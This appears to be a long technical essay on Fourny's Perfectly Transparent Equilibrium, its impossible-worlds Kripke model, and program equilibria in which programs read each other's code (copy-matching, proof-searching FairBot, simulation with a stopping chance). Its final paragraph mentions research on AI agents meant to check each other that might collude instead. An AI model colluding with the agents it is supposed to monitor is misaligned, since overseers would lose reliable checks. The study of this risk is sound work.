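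Fourny formally defines the idea for symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies and exchanging their roles exchanges their payoffs. In the payoff table of such a game, the outcomes where everyone chooses the same strategy lie on the diagonal. The Hofstadter equilibrium is the diagonal outcome with the highest payoff. If no payoffs are tied, it exists and is unique.

In one of Fourny's examples, two players have a dollar each and can put none, half or all of it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so each dollar a player contributes returns only 75 cents to that player. At the Nash equilibrium, neither contributes. If both contribute the same amount, each ends up with $1, $1.25 or $1.50, so superrational players put in everything. The elimination reaches the same outcome in three rounds, with thresholds of $1, $1.25 and $1.50.

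If a symmetric game has a PTE, it is the Hofstadter equilibrium. The elimination treats all players alike, so if an off-diagonal outcome survived, swapping the strategies of two players who chose differently would give another surviving outcome. Only one outcome can survive, so the PTE lies on the diagonal. All players get the same payoff in each diagonal outcome, so they agree on which one is best. Every player would prefer that outcome to any other on the diagonal, and the PTE is always Pareto optimal, so the PTE must be the best diagonal outcome.

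The converse fails in Chicken. Superrational drivers swerve because swerving together gives them 2, while crashing gives them 0. The two theories disagree about what would have happened if the row driver had gone straight. On Hofstadter's view, the column driver would have gone straight too. Perfect prediction rules this out in the first round, because in a crash either driver would have done better by swerving, whatever the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player had defected, the other would have defected too. Mutual defection is at least individually rational, so the two theories agree there.

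Fourny concludes that perfect prediction is slightly more demanding than superrationality. But the difference does not seem small in Chicken, where superrationality recommends swerving and perfect prediction recommends nothing. A defender of superrationality could say that the drivers need only assume that they reason alike, and that it is too much to require them to be rational in a crash as well.

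Hofstadter's idea is also broader than the formal version in that it lets players randomise, which Fourny's players cannot do. His column includes a letter from an imaginary oil trillionaire to twenty leading rational thinkers, who win a billion dollars only if exactly one of them replies by telegram. If all twenty choose alike, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does, and no one wins. The superrational solution is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one arrives.

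### How often a PTE exists

Like Chicken, roughly one in four of the 12 million three-strategy games in Fourny's comparison with Halpern and Pass had no PTE. In the games that did have one, more than 999 in a thousand PTEs were minimax rationalizable, as were all those he found in games with two strategies per player.

Fourny proves that symmetric games cannot produce an exception either. The Hofstadter equilibrium gives a player at least as much as any other diagonal outcome, and each diagonal outcome gives at least the worst payoff of the strategy used there. So no strategy's worst payoff can exceed the best payoff from the Hofstadter strategy, as minimax domination would require. This remains true when other strategies are deleted symmetrically.

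Each player can rank nine outcomes in 362,880 ways, so there are about 132 billion games of this size, and the search covered less than a hundredth of one percent of them. If the sample was random, it was large enough to estimate a proportion, but it may have missed rare kinds of exception. Fourny and Sulser (2020) later released a random sample of 204,350,000 such games, along with 100,000 four-player games, in *Data on the existence ratio and social utility of Nash equilibria*.

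The figure of three in four looks less damaging beside the Nash equilibrium, which can also be missing when players cannot randomise. In a random game of this size without ties, each of the nine outcomes is a Nash equilibrium with probability 1/9. Two can be Nash equilibria together only if they share neither a row nor a column, and correcting for double counting gives the probability that at least one exists:

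1 − 18/81 + 6/729 ≈ 0.79.

So a PTE is missing only slightly more often than a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

However, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise. Fourny would have to change his theory to use the same remedy, because its payoffs only rank outcomes and so give players no way to compare lotteries.

### Is a missing equilibrium a defect?

Fourny argues that his theory gives an answer even for games like Chicken. The answer is that no outcome is compatible with the theory's assumptions, just as the answer to some equations is that they have no solution. We should therefore not expect two drivers in Chicken to be rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world.

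Elimination can also remove every outcome. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. If each would rather go alone to their own favourite than alone to the other's, the first round removes the outcome in which each goes alone to the event they like less. The second removes the outcome in which each goes alone to the event they prefer. Only the two outcomes in which they go together remain. Each person's threshold is now the payoff from going together to their own favourite, and both outcomes are removed because each gives one person less than that.

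If the last two outcomes differ in only one player's strategy, the one that player prefers survives. If they differ in both players' strategies, one survives only if both players prefer it. The opera and football game has no PTE because its last two outcomes differ in both players' strategies and the players disagree about which is better.

Non-existence is a reasonable result for a theory of which assumptions can hold together, but it is a serious gap in a theory of how to play. The drivers still have to do something, and a proof that their situation is impossible does not tell them whether to swerve. Dupuy replies that players need only believe in perfect prediction, but a driver who believes in it and follows the argument to the end discovers that his belief contradicts itself. The proposal that players sign a contract to act as if perfect prediction held also fails, because there is no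 outcome to write into it.

### When the players move in turn

The gap disappears in games where players move one after another and see every earlier move. For these games, Fourny and colleagues define the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, which rests on the same assumptions as the PTE, and prove that without ties it always exists, is unique and is Pareto optimal. To find it, they work forwards from the first move and delete outcomes that a player would have avoided after predicting them. In Peter and Mary's game of trust, this removes the outcome where she cheats, so trusting her becomes his better choice. In Chicken, if the row driver chooses first and the column driver sees his choice, the crash is eliminated as before. Going straight then guarantees him 3, so he goes straight and she swerves. She cannot use the same argument against him because she has no earlier move. Rewriting a sequential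 game as a payoff table leaves out the order of moves, and Fourny notes that the PTE of the table does not always match the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium of the original game. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) defines a more general equilibrium for games in which players may see some earlier moves but not others. It includes both earlier equilibria as special cases, and it does not always exist because it also covers simultaneous games like Chicken.

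## A possible-worlds model of perfect prediction

If the elimination succeeds, only one outcome is left, but the players must still compare it with others to judge whether they chose well. Fourny's July 2018 working paper, *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, explains how they can. He keeps the eliminated outcomes as impossible worlds and arranges all the worlds in levels. A player who supposes he had chosen differently considers a world one level down, where players have excluded fewer outcomes.

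Fourny uses a Kripke model, which consists of a set of worlds and relations that link each world to the worlds a player there takes into account. Game theorists usually give each player one such relation, for knowledge. Fourny adds a second for each player, for logical possibility.

### Knowledge and logical possibility

The knowledge relation links a world to all the worlds that the player cannot rule out. As before, he knows an event if it happens in all of them. The logical relation links a world to all the worlds that he considers logically possible, including worlds that he knows are not actual. An event is necessary if it happens in all of these worlds.

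Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and both know it. The row player knows that they do not both defect, but he may still think that they could have done so without contradiction. In that case, he knows that they both cooperate even though it is not necessary that they do.

In Fourny's model, each player can rule out every world except the actual one, so players know everything that is true there. This includes what would happen if anyone switched strategy and whether that switch is logically possible. Fourny calls this factual omniscience. Players therefore know the strategies automatically, so all the difficulty lies in the logical relation.

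That relation enters through the definition of rationality. Write σ(w) for the outcome at world w, and f(w, i, τᵢ) for the closest world in which player i plays τᵢ. Player i is rational at a logically possible world w if, for every alternative strategy τᵢ,

uᵢ(σ(w)) ≥ uᵢ(σ(f(w, i, τᵢ))), provided that i considers f(w, i, τᵢ) logically possible.

A player may therefore ignore a better payoff if it lies in a world that he considers impossible.

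### Why the model needs impossible worlds

If A is impossible and the model contains only possible worlds, there is no closest world where A is true. On Lewis's account, "if A were true, B would be true" is then true whatever B is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) gives the example of Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that mathematicians would have been amazed if he had, and false that they would not have been, but on Lewis's account both are true. Similarly, if a player has proved that he cannot defect, it is true on this account both that defecting would have given him 1 and that it would have given him 3.

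Logicians also use impossible worlds to describe people who reason imperfectly. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* explains that an agent in an ordinary Kripke model knows every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows. This problem of logical omniscience makes such models unsuitable for studying, say, a codebreaker who cannot factor a large number. One remedy is to add worlds where logical truths can fail, and to list by hand the statements that hold in each. Fourny applies this remedy to what players consider possible rather than to what they know.

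He also uses Kripke's older idea of non-normal worlds, where ordinary logic still holds but everything counts as possible and nothing as necessary. His model therefore contains three kinds of worlds.

| World | Does ordinary logic hold? | What players there consider possible | What is necessary there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Exactly the logically possible worlds | Whatever is true in all of those |
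| Non-normal but logically possible | Yes | Every world, even impossible ones | Nothing |
| Logically impossible | Not always; truth values set by hand | Every world | Nothing |

### Worlds in levels

In Fourny's main construction, the canonical model, a world is an outcome paired with a level, a whole number from 0 up. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, so it has four worlds at each level. All worlds at level 0 are logically impossible. At any higher level k, a world is logically possible if and only if its outcome belongs to Sₖ, the set of outcomes that survive k rounds of elimination. The possible worlds at level 1 are non-normal, and those at level 2 and above are normal.

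If a player at level k switches to another strategy, the closest-state function moves him to level k − 1, where he gets his worst outcome among those in Sₖ₋₁ that use the new strategy. If no outcome with that strategy has survived, the other players keep their strategies, and the world he reaches is impossible.

Fourny describes the levels as degrees of logical omniscience. A logically possible world has level-1 logical omniscience if it is non-normal. Players there have excluded nothing yet, so every deviation counts as possible. For k ≥ 2, a logically possible world has level-k logical omniscience if it meets these conditions:

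- It is normal, so the players know exactly which worlds are logically possible.
- Any deviation leads to a world with level-(k − 1) logical omniscience.
- Some logically possible world with level-(k − 1) logical omniscience has the same outcome.

The last condition prevents an outcome that players have excluded at one level from returning at a higher one. Fourny compares the levels to the steps a computer takes to work out the PTE.

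### The prisoner's dilemma, level by level

The next table is for the row player. It omits the worlds already eliminated and the outcomes in which he alone defects, which the column player's payoffs rule out in the same way.

| Level | Outcome | Row's payoff | If he switched | Payoff after switching | Is the outcome possible at this level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | 2 | Both defect, level 0 | 1 | Yes |
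| 1 | Both defect | 1 | He cooperates alone, level 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | He cooperates alone | 0 | Both defect, level 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | Both cooperate | 2 | Both defect, level 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Both defect | 1 | Both cooperate, level 1 | 2 | No |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 2 | He defects alone, level 2 | 3, in an impossible world | Yes |

At level 1, the row player can defend mutual defection by saying that he might have cooperated alone. Players at this level count every world as possible, so he can appeal to one in which he would have been irrational. At level 2, the only outcome left in which he cooperates is mutual cooperation, which gives him 2, so he can no longer defend mutual defection, and it is eliminated.

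Mutual cooperation passes at level 2 because the player would have got 1 by defecting. This comparison is legitimate in the model because mutual defection is still possible one level down. It seemed illegitimate before because Fourny had already shown that mutual defection was impossible.

The levels also stop the endless switching that made perfect prediction look contradictory. If the row player switches to defection from mutual cooperation at level 2, he moves to mutual defection at level 1. If he then switches back, he cooperates alone at level 0 and gets a payoff of 0, rather than returning to level 2. His payoff falls at each step, as rationality requires, and the switching ends at level 0, an impossible world where he is rational only because Fourny stipulates it.

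In Chicken, level 1 contains three possible worlds, one for each outcome except the crash, and level 2 contains none. The canonical model of Chicken therefore has no normal worlds, so rationality is not necessary in any of its worlds.

### What the theorems establish

Fourny proves that his assumptions pick out the same outcomes as the elimination, in three theorems:

- At level 1, the outcomes that players can reach if they are rational and know the strategies are exactly the individually rational ones.
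- At any level k ≥ 2, the outcomes that they can reach under necessary rationality and necessary knowledge of strategies are exactly those in Sₖ.
- An outcome is the PTE if and only if players can reach it in this way at every level from 2 upwards.

The result for level 1 was already known. For higher levels, one half of the proof uses the canonical model, in which a deviation from level k leads to the worst surviving outcome of the new strategy. That outcome gives the deviator at most the threshold for round k. Every outcome in Sₖ gives the player at least that threshold, so it is rational not to deviate.

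For the other half, Fourny must show that no other model allows a further outcome, which is true only if he restricts which models count. In one model of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only possible outcome at every level. At level 1, the row player justifies defecting by comparing it with the world where he cooperates alone. At higher levels, he considers cooperating impossible, so he needs no justification. Everyone is rational and knows the strategies in every possible world, but both players defect.

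Fourny excludes such models by requiring full support. Roughly, a model has full support if, at each level, it contains every outcome that players could reach at that level in some other model with full support at the level below. The model just described fails because it leaves out mutual cooperation at level 1. (As written, the definition also requires a logically possible world for every outcome of the game, which would exclude the canonical model itself. Fourny's proof checks only that every outcome has a world of some kind, and that is presumably what he meant.)

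Full support is a reasonable requirement, since players should not overlook possibilities that their assumptions allow. But the requirement matches the elimination round by round, as the levels do. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the elimination rests on a consistent model, but weaker evidence that perfect reasoners would have to carry it out.

### Elimination as an imaginary conversation

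*Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games* (van Benthem, 2006) also connects elimination with knowledge, but without using impossible worlds. It treats each round of elimination as an announcement, after which everyone discards the worlds where the announcement is false.

His main example is a puzzle about three children, two of whom have muddy foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not his or her own, so there are eight possible combinations. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which leaves seven. He then asks whether anyone knows if he or she is muddy. Nobody does, which rules out the three combinations with only one muddy child, because that child would have seen two clean foreheads and known. Now the two muddy children can each work out that they are muddy, and once they say so, only the actual combination is left.

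For games, van Benthem starts with one world for each strategy profile, and each player knows only his or her own action. The players then imagine repeatedly announcing that they are rational, in what he calls "reflection time". If each announces that, for every alternative action still available, the chosen action might be at least as good, then repeating the announcement has the same effect as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, meaning those that do worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do.

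Fourny's elimination also fits this pattern. The players would repeatedly announce that everyone gets at least his or her threshold, and recalculate the thresholds each time. This reduces the four worlds of the prisoner's dilemma to two and then one, and the four worlds of Chicken to three and then none. Van Benthem calls an announcement self-fulfilling in a model if repeating it ends with at least one world left, where the announcement has become common knowledge, and self-refuting otherwise. The announcement about thresholds would be self-fulfilling in games with a PTE and self-refuting in games without one.

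This also helps explain why Fourny needs full support. For some announcements, a world that survives when the players start from a small set of worlds also survives when they start from any larger set containing it. Van Benthem shows that one such announcement, that each player's action is a best reply to at least one action the other might take, leads to the same final result whether the players speak together or in turn. Under the announcement about thresholds, however, mutual defection survives if it is the only world but not if mutual cooperation is also included. Leaving out a world at the start can therefore change the result.

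As the rounds go on, van Benthem's players learn what the others will do. Fourny's players know this at every level, and at higher levels they rule out more of what could have happened. Van Benthem also discards eliminated worlds for good, whereas Fourny keeps them at lower levels because his players still have to consider what they would have got by deviating.

Reasoning in rounds does not by itself favour cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single announcement by van Benthem's players that each may be making a best reply rules out every outcome except mutual defection. Fourny's players cooperate because they use a different standard of rationality, with different assumptions about deviations.

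### Rational for want of an alternative

From level 3 upwards, a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is rational only because he considers defecting impossible. Fourny acknowledges this consequence of his definition, but it conflicts with his own explanation that players cooperate because if one had defected, the other would have defected too. That conditional is true at levels 1 and 2 of the canonical model but false at level 3, where no outcome with defection has survived and the rule therefore keeps the other player's strategy fixed. In the closest world where the row player defects, the column player still cooperates and the row player gets 3. A follower of Nash would compare this payoff with the payoff from cooperating, and the row player ignores it only because he considers that world impossible.

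In Sulser's game from the previous section, the row player gets 6 from D at the PTE. At level 2, switching to F would have given him 5. At level 3, it would have given him 7 in an impossible world.

Van Benthem describes a similar problem. If players compare an action only with the alternatives left in the current model, then in a model with one world every player's action is trivially best, even if no player's action is best in the original game. He therefore also defines a best reply relative to all the actions in the original game, including those that players have eliminated.

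The trouble comes partly from Fourny's choice of closest worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Nolan proposed that every possible world, however odd, should be closer to a given possible world than any impossible world is. Fourny rejects this ordering and argues that a player who reasons well enough to see that a deviation is contradictory should reach an impossible world when he supposes it. At level 3 of the prisoner's dilemma, the closest world where the row player defects is therefore an impossible one at level 2, even though a possible one exists at level 1.

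A rule closer to Nolan's would give the player a real comparison. Suppose a deviation led to the deviator's worst surviving outcome under the new strategy, at the most recent level where that strategy still had one. The row player would then compare 2 with 1 at every level from 2 upwards in the prisoner's dilemma, and 6 with 5 in Sulser's game. The PTE always passes this test, because the worst outcome at that level gives the player no more than the threshold for the next round, and the PTE meets every threshold.

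This change would leave the surviving sets as they are, but Fourny would have to give up the rule that each deviation lowers the level by exactly one. It also wouldn't help with strategies that lose all their outcomes in the first round, because those outcomes then exist only at level 0, where every world is impossible. The worst of those outcomes still gives the player less than the PTE does, but that comparison would not count under Fourny's definition.

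### Necessary, but not necessarily necessary

In Fourny's model, rationality can be necessary without being necessarily necessary, which many systems of modal logic rule out. At level 2 and above, rationality is necessary because the players are rational in every logically possible world. But some of those worlds are at level 1, where nothing is necessary, so it cannot be necessary that rationality is necessary.

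Perfect prediction requires no more than this, but the argument for cooperating also depends on what happens at level 1. A player at level 2 cooperates because defecting would have led to mutual defection at level 1. Defecting is rational for both players there only because each thinks that cooperating might have meant cooperating alone. But the player at level 2 already knows that no rational player who knows the outcome cooperates alone. So he must suppose that if he had defected, neither player would have known this.

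Choosing a different strategy should not make anyone worse at logic. The loss would be easier to justify if it affected only the deviator, whose deviation might have been a slip in reasoning. In Fourny's model, the other players lose just as much logical ability, although they have done nothing unusual. He accepts this because it allows the other assumptions to hold, and says that combining factual omniscience with necessary rationality requires it. The repair therefore makes the argument for cooperation consistent, but a follower of Nash has no independent reason to accept it.

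### The impossibility conjecture

Fourny conjectures that no "useful" Kripke model can combine factual omniscience, full logical omniscience and necessary rationality, but he doesn't prove this or define "useful".

The term "full logical omniscience" also needs care here. In the sense that Halpern and Pucella discuss, it means knowing every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows. Fourny's players already have that, because they know everything that is true, which he explicitly says includes the truths of logic. But after enough supposed deviations, they can no longer reason equally well. In the model, this means that enough switches take them out of the normal worlds.

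If the conjecture means this, the argument about endless switching already proves a version of it. A player who always stayed in normal worlds when he switched would have to consider every normal world, because they are all logically possible. His payoff would then fall at each switch, which cannot go on forever in a finite game.

On a weaker reading, where full logical omniscience means only that the players know exactly which worlds are logically possible, the conjecture depends on the word "useful". A model with a single possible world then has all three properties, whatever outcome that world contains. Even a player who cooperates alone counts as rational in it, because he considers every alternative impossible. Fourny presumably means "useful" to exclude such a model, since it gives no information about how to play.

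Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* presents an impossibility result for a different problem, describing people who reason imperfectly. He notes that if anything can be true in an impossible world, it is easy to describe someone who cannot make even the simplest deduction. Fourny's players make every deduction in the world they are in, and lose some of that ability only in the worlds they suppose.

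Halpern and Pass avoid the problem by not requiring a player to have been rational after his own deviation. Their theory covers every degree of transparency short of full transparency, including players who cannot see each other's choices at all. Fourny places the PTE at full transparency, which he calls a singularity because it is the only case in which the players prove that some of the worlds they were comparing are impossible. He takes the rare games where the PTE is not minimax rationalizable as evidence of this singularity.

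## Program equilibrium and the outcomes it supports

Fourny assumes that players know each other's strategies. In a program game, the programs can get some of this information by reading each other's code.

### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's 1945 point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file. Other programs can therefore read it and compare it with their own text. In one example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public, and their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If both send programs to the same computer, each program can base its decision on the other's text.

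The program game is built on an ordinary finite game, the base game. Each player i submits a program pᵢ, which receives the texts of all the programs and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. The computer makes any random draw only when it carries out the output, so a program can read another's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Let Uᵢ(p) be player i's expected payoff when the players submit the programs p = (p₁, …, pₙ). Then p is a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program qᵢ,

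Uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(qᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

This is the Nash condition applied to programs instead of actions. When one player deviates, the others' programs stay fixed, but their actions may change because their programs now read a different text.

Programs that examine each other might never finish. Tennenholtz prevents this with a programming language that has no loops, so every program stops. A player who submits an invalid program gets a payoff lower than any in the base game.

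### Cooperating with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is the same as mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If the row player submits any other text, the column player's program defects, and the row player gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Either way he does worse than if he had not deviated, and the same holds for the column player. Mutual cooperation is therefore the outcome of a program equilibrium, although the players meet only once and defecting is still the better action against any fixed action.

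Mutual defection is also an equilibrium outcome. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program will defect whatever code it reads.

Several people found the copy-matching program independently. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) were the first to show that it sustains cooperation. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz found it again, and each also proved a general theorem about the payoffs that such programs can support.

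### The payoffs that programs can support

For the general theorem, the players need a way to punish a deviator in any game. Tennenholtz defines player i's threat point as

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of ( max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ),

where each of the other players may randomise, independently of the rest, and player i then chooses the best reply to their probabilities. This is the minmax payoff, with randomised punishments allowed. In matching pennies, with 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the threat point is 1/2, halfway between the maximin and minmax payoffs without randomisation, because an opponent who shows each side half the time leaves no reply that does better.

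Tennenholtz calls a combination of payoffs feasible if the players can produce it by choosing actions, with or without independent randomisation. He calls it individually rational if it gives every player i at least vᵢ. He proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

To support a given combination of payoffs, all players submit the same program text. It contains a strategy for each player, which together produce the target payoffs, and, for each player i, the strategies the others should use to hold i down to vᵢ. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part of the target. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i. A lone deviator therefore gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than his target payoff.

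The paper proves only this direction, but the other has a short proof when there are two players. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise can guarantee vᵢ by fixing the right probabilities in advance. A program that outputs those probabilities whatever it reads therefore gives the player at least vᵢ against any opponent. Each player can always switch to such a program, so no player gets less than vᵢ in equilibrium.

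Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after similar results about repeated games, where players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a deviator in later rounds. In program games, the programs detect a deviation before anyone has acted, so they punish it in the same round.

Independent randomisation cannot produce some natural arrangements. For example, a couple who want to spend an evening together but disagree about opera and football might like to toss one coin and go together to whichever event it picks. If each randomises separately, they will sometimes end up apart. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, solves this with a technique adapted from Adam Kalai and colleagues. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program. The programs combine the strings, setting each bit to 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree,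 and use the result to pick a joint outcome. If one string is uniformly random, so is the result, and the other player cannot bias it.

### Finding a proof instead of a match

Copy-matching fails if the texts differ at all. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space has the same effect. The players must therefore agree on an exact text beforehand, and the program game gives them no way to do so.

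A more robust program would respond to what the other program does. One way to do this is to run the other program and cooperate if it cooperates. If both players submit this program, neither program ever acts, because each starts by running the other, which starts by running the first, and so on.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) instead proposes programs that search for proofs. Its FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in a fixed system of arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. This still looks circular when FairBot plays a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect the search to fail and both to defect.

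Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both copies cooperate.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each copy then finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.
2. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, since it concerns only how the two programs work.
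4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. Each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem supplies a single finite proof, so no infinite chain of proofs about proofs is needed. Neither program has to run the other to find the proof.

The pair is also an equilibrium if the system proves only true statements. Against a program that defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the deviator gets 1 instead of 2.

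An unlimited search for a proof might never end, and no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists. Critch therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this kind called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to k symbols long and defects if it finds none. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough.

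CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies with large enough k defect against each other even though they cooperate by default, because Löb's theorem works equally well when P is the statement that both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also work out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which had been an open question. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

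Such searches have limits. Suppose a program cooperates only because its own search of k symbols has failed. To prove that it cooperates, DupocBot must prove that the search fails, and the shortest proof of this may be longer than k. In some pairings, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

Programs can also run each other safely if the chain of simulations is sure to end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that immediately cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own source code as input and copies the result.

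When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε program runs, counting the original one. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so the original program cooperates too.

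A program that always defects does worse. It meets cooperation with probability ε, which gives it 3, and defection otherwise, which gives it 1. Its expected payoff is 1 + 2ε, so if ε is 0.1, it gets 1.2 instead of 2. More generally, a deviator who defects with probability q gets 2 − q(1 − 2ε), and no such deviation pays as long as ε is at most 1/2. (These figures treat the payoffs as amounts and not just as rankings.)

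Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program uses the opponent's simulated move in place of a previous one. He also extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single play.

Simulation cannot support every payoff in the folk theorem, even with two players, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With three players, each program may have to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Proof-based programs do not support every payoff in general either. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*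 reports that none of the robust approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for any number of players.

### Are these the individually rational outcomes?

Fourny writes that, for any game, the program equilibria are the individually rational outcomes. His threshold for individual rationality is the maximin payoff without randomisation, whereas Tennenholtz uses the minmax payoff with randomisation. The two thresholds are equal in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, but in the following game, which comes from neither author, Tennenholtz's threshold is high enough to exclude the PTE.

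| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each player's maximin payoff is 1, which eliminates both outcomes in row B. The column player prefers (1, 3) of the two remaining outcomes, so her threshold rises to 3. This eliminates the other outcome and leaves (1, 3) as the PTE. The row player gets exactly his maximin payoff there.

Suppose first that all programs are deterministic. The row player submits a constant program that plays A. The column player submits a program that runs his program on the text of her own, then plays Left if the result is A and Right if it is B. The outcome is (1, 3). If he changes his program, he gets 1 when the new one plays A and 0 when it plays B. She already gets her best payoff, so neither gains by deviating. A deviating program might run hers in return and never stop, but a rule that gives its owner a bad enough payoff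 makes this unprofitable. So (1, 3) is the outcome of a program equilibrium, as Fourny's statement requires.

Now let programs randomise, with hidden draws, as Tennenholtz does. For this the payoffs have to be amounts, so that players can compare averages. The row player can submit a program that plays A and B with probability 1/2 each. His expected payoff is

- against Left, ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5
- against Right, ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

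The column player's program can read that the row player is randomising, but it must choose before it has access to the result. Whatever it chooses, the row player gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 he gets at the PTE. So (1, 3) is not the outcome of any program equilibrium in this setting.

The row player cannot guarantee more than 1.5, because the column player can play Left with probability 3/4, which gives him 1.5 from either row. She can get at most 2.75 in a program equilibrium, where he plays A and she plays Left with probability 3/4 and Right with probability 1/4. This is slightly less than her payoff at the PTE, because she has to give up some of it to keep him from deviating.

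In a third case, programs are deterministic and can only compare texts. The column player's program then responds to every unfamiliar text with the same action. If that action is Left, the row player can deviate to a program that plays B and get 2. If it is Right, he can deviate to one that plays A and get 3. So his threshold is 2, the minmax payoff without randomisation.

| What a program can respond to | Row player's threshold | Single outcomes that programs support |
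|---|---|---|
| The other program's action, without randomisation | 1 | (1, 3) and (3, 2) |
| The other program's probabilities, but not its draw | 1.5 | (3, 2) |
| Only whether the texts match, without randomisation | 2 | (3, 2) |

The column player's threshold is 1 in every row of the table. Fourny's statement is therefore correct if programs are deterministic and each can predict what a deviating program will do. These conditions suit his theory, which excludes randomisation, but the theorem he cites has a different setting.

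The figure of 1.5 depends on the size of the payoffs, but (1, 3) fails because of how they are ranked. The same thing happens in any two-player game without ties where a player's maximin payoff is below his minmax payoff, both calculated without randomisation. One row guarantees the row player his maximin payoff, and because there are no ties, only one column holds him to it. Some other row must give him more against that column, or else the column player could always hold him to his maximin payoff by choosing that column. If he switches to that other row with a small enough probability, he gains against that column and stays above his maximin payoff against all the others. So he can guarantee more than his maximin payoff, and no outcome that gives him only his maximin payoff can be a program equilibrium.

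The small game used earlier to illustrate the elimination is another example, since it differs from this one only in that the row player's payoffs of 2 and 3 are swapped. But many games are unaffected. In Sulser's three-by-three game, randomisation raises the column player's threshold from 3 to about 4.15. The three individually rational outcomes give her 8, 5 and 6, so all three, including the PTE, remain program equilibria.

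Whether the opponent can see the result of a random draw matters more than whether anyone randomises. In Fortnow's model, players may choose their programs at random, but the programs must be deterministic. If the row player tosses a coin to decide whether to submit "play A" or "play B", the column player's program reads the submitted program and responds to it. The row player then gets 1 or 0, and the coin toss gains him nothing.

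Fortnow calls his threshold the "pure minimax", but his formulas for it contain errors, such as using one player's payoffs to define the other's threshold. In his proof, however, a program that reads an unfamiliar opponent's text simulates it and then picks the action that minimises the deviator's payoff. This limits the deviator to the pure-strategy maximin payoff, which is the threshold Fourny needs.

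Even so, Fortnow does not show that programs can support (1, 3) exactly. His players lose a small fraction of their payoff for every step of computation, and his theorem guarantees only payoffs as close to a target as one likes. In the equilibrium described above, the column player would save time by replacing her program with one that always plays Left. The row player could then switch to B and get 2. So (1, 3) holds only if she is willing to check his program, even though checking never changes what she does in equilibrium.

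### Programs that see only part of each other

A hidden draw is a small gap in what one program can learn about another. Duclaux and colleagues study larger gaps, with an interest in AI agents that are supposed to check each other but might collude instead, often with only partial access to one another. They use "full transparency" to mean that each program receives the other's exact code, which is a much weaker condition than perfect prediction in every possible world.

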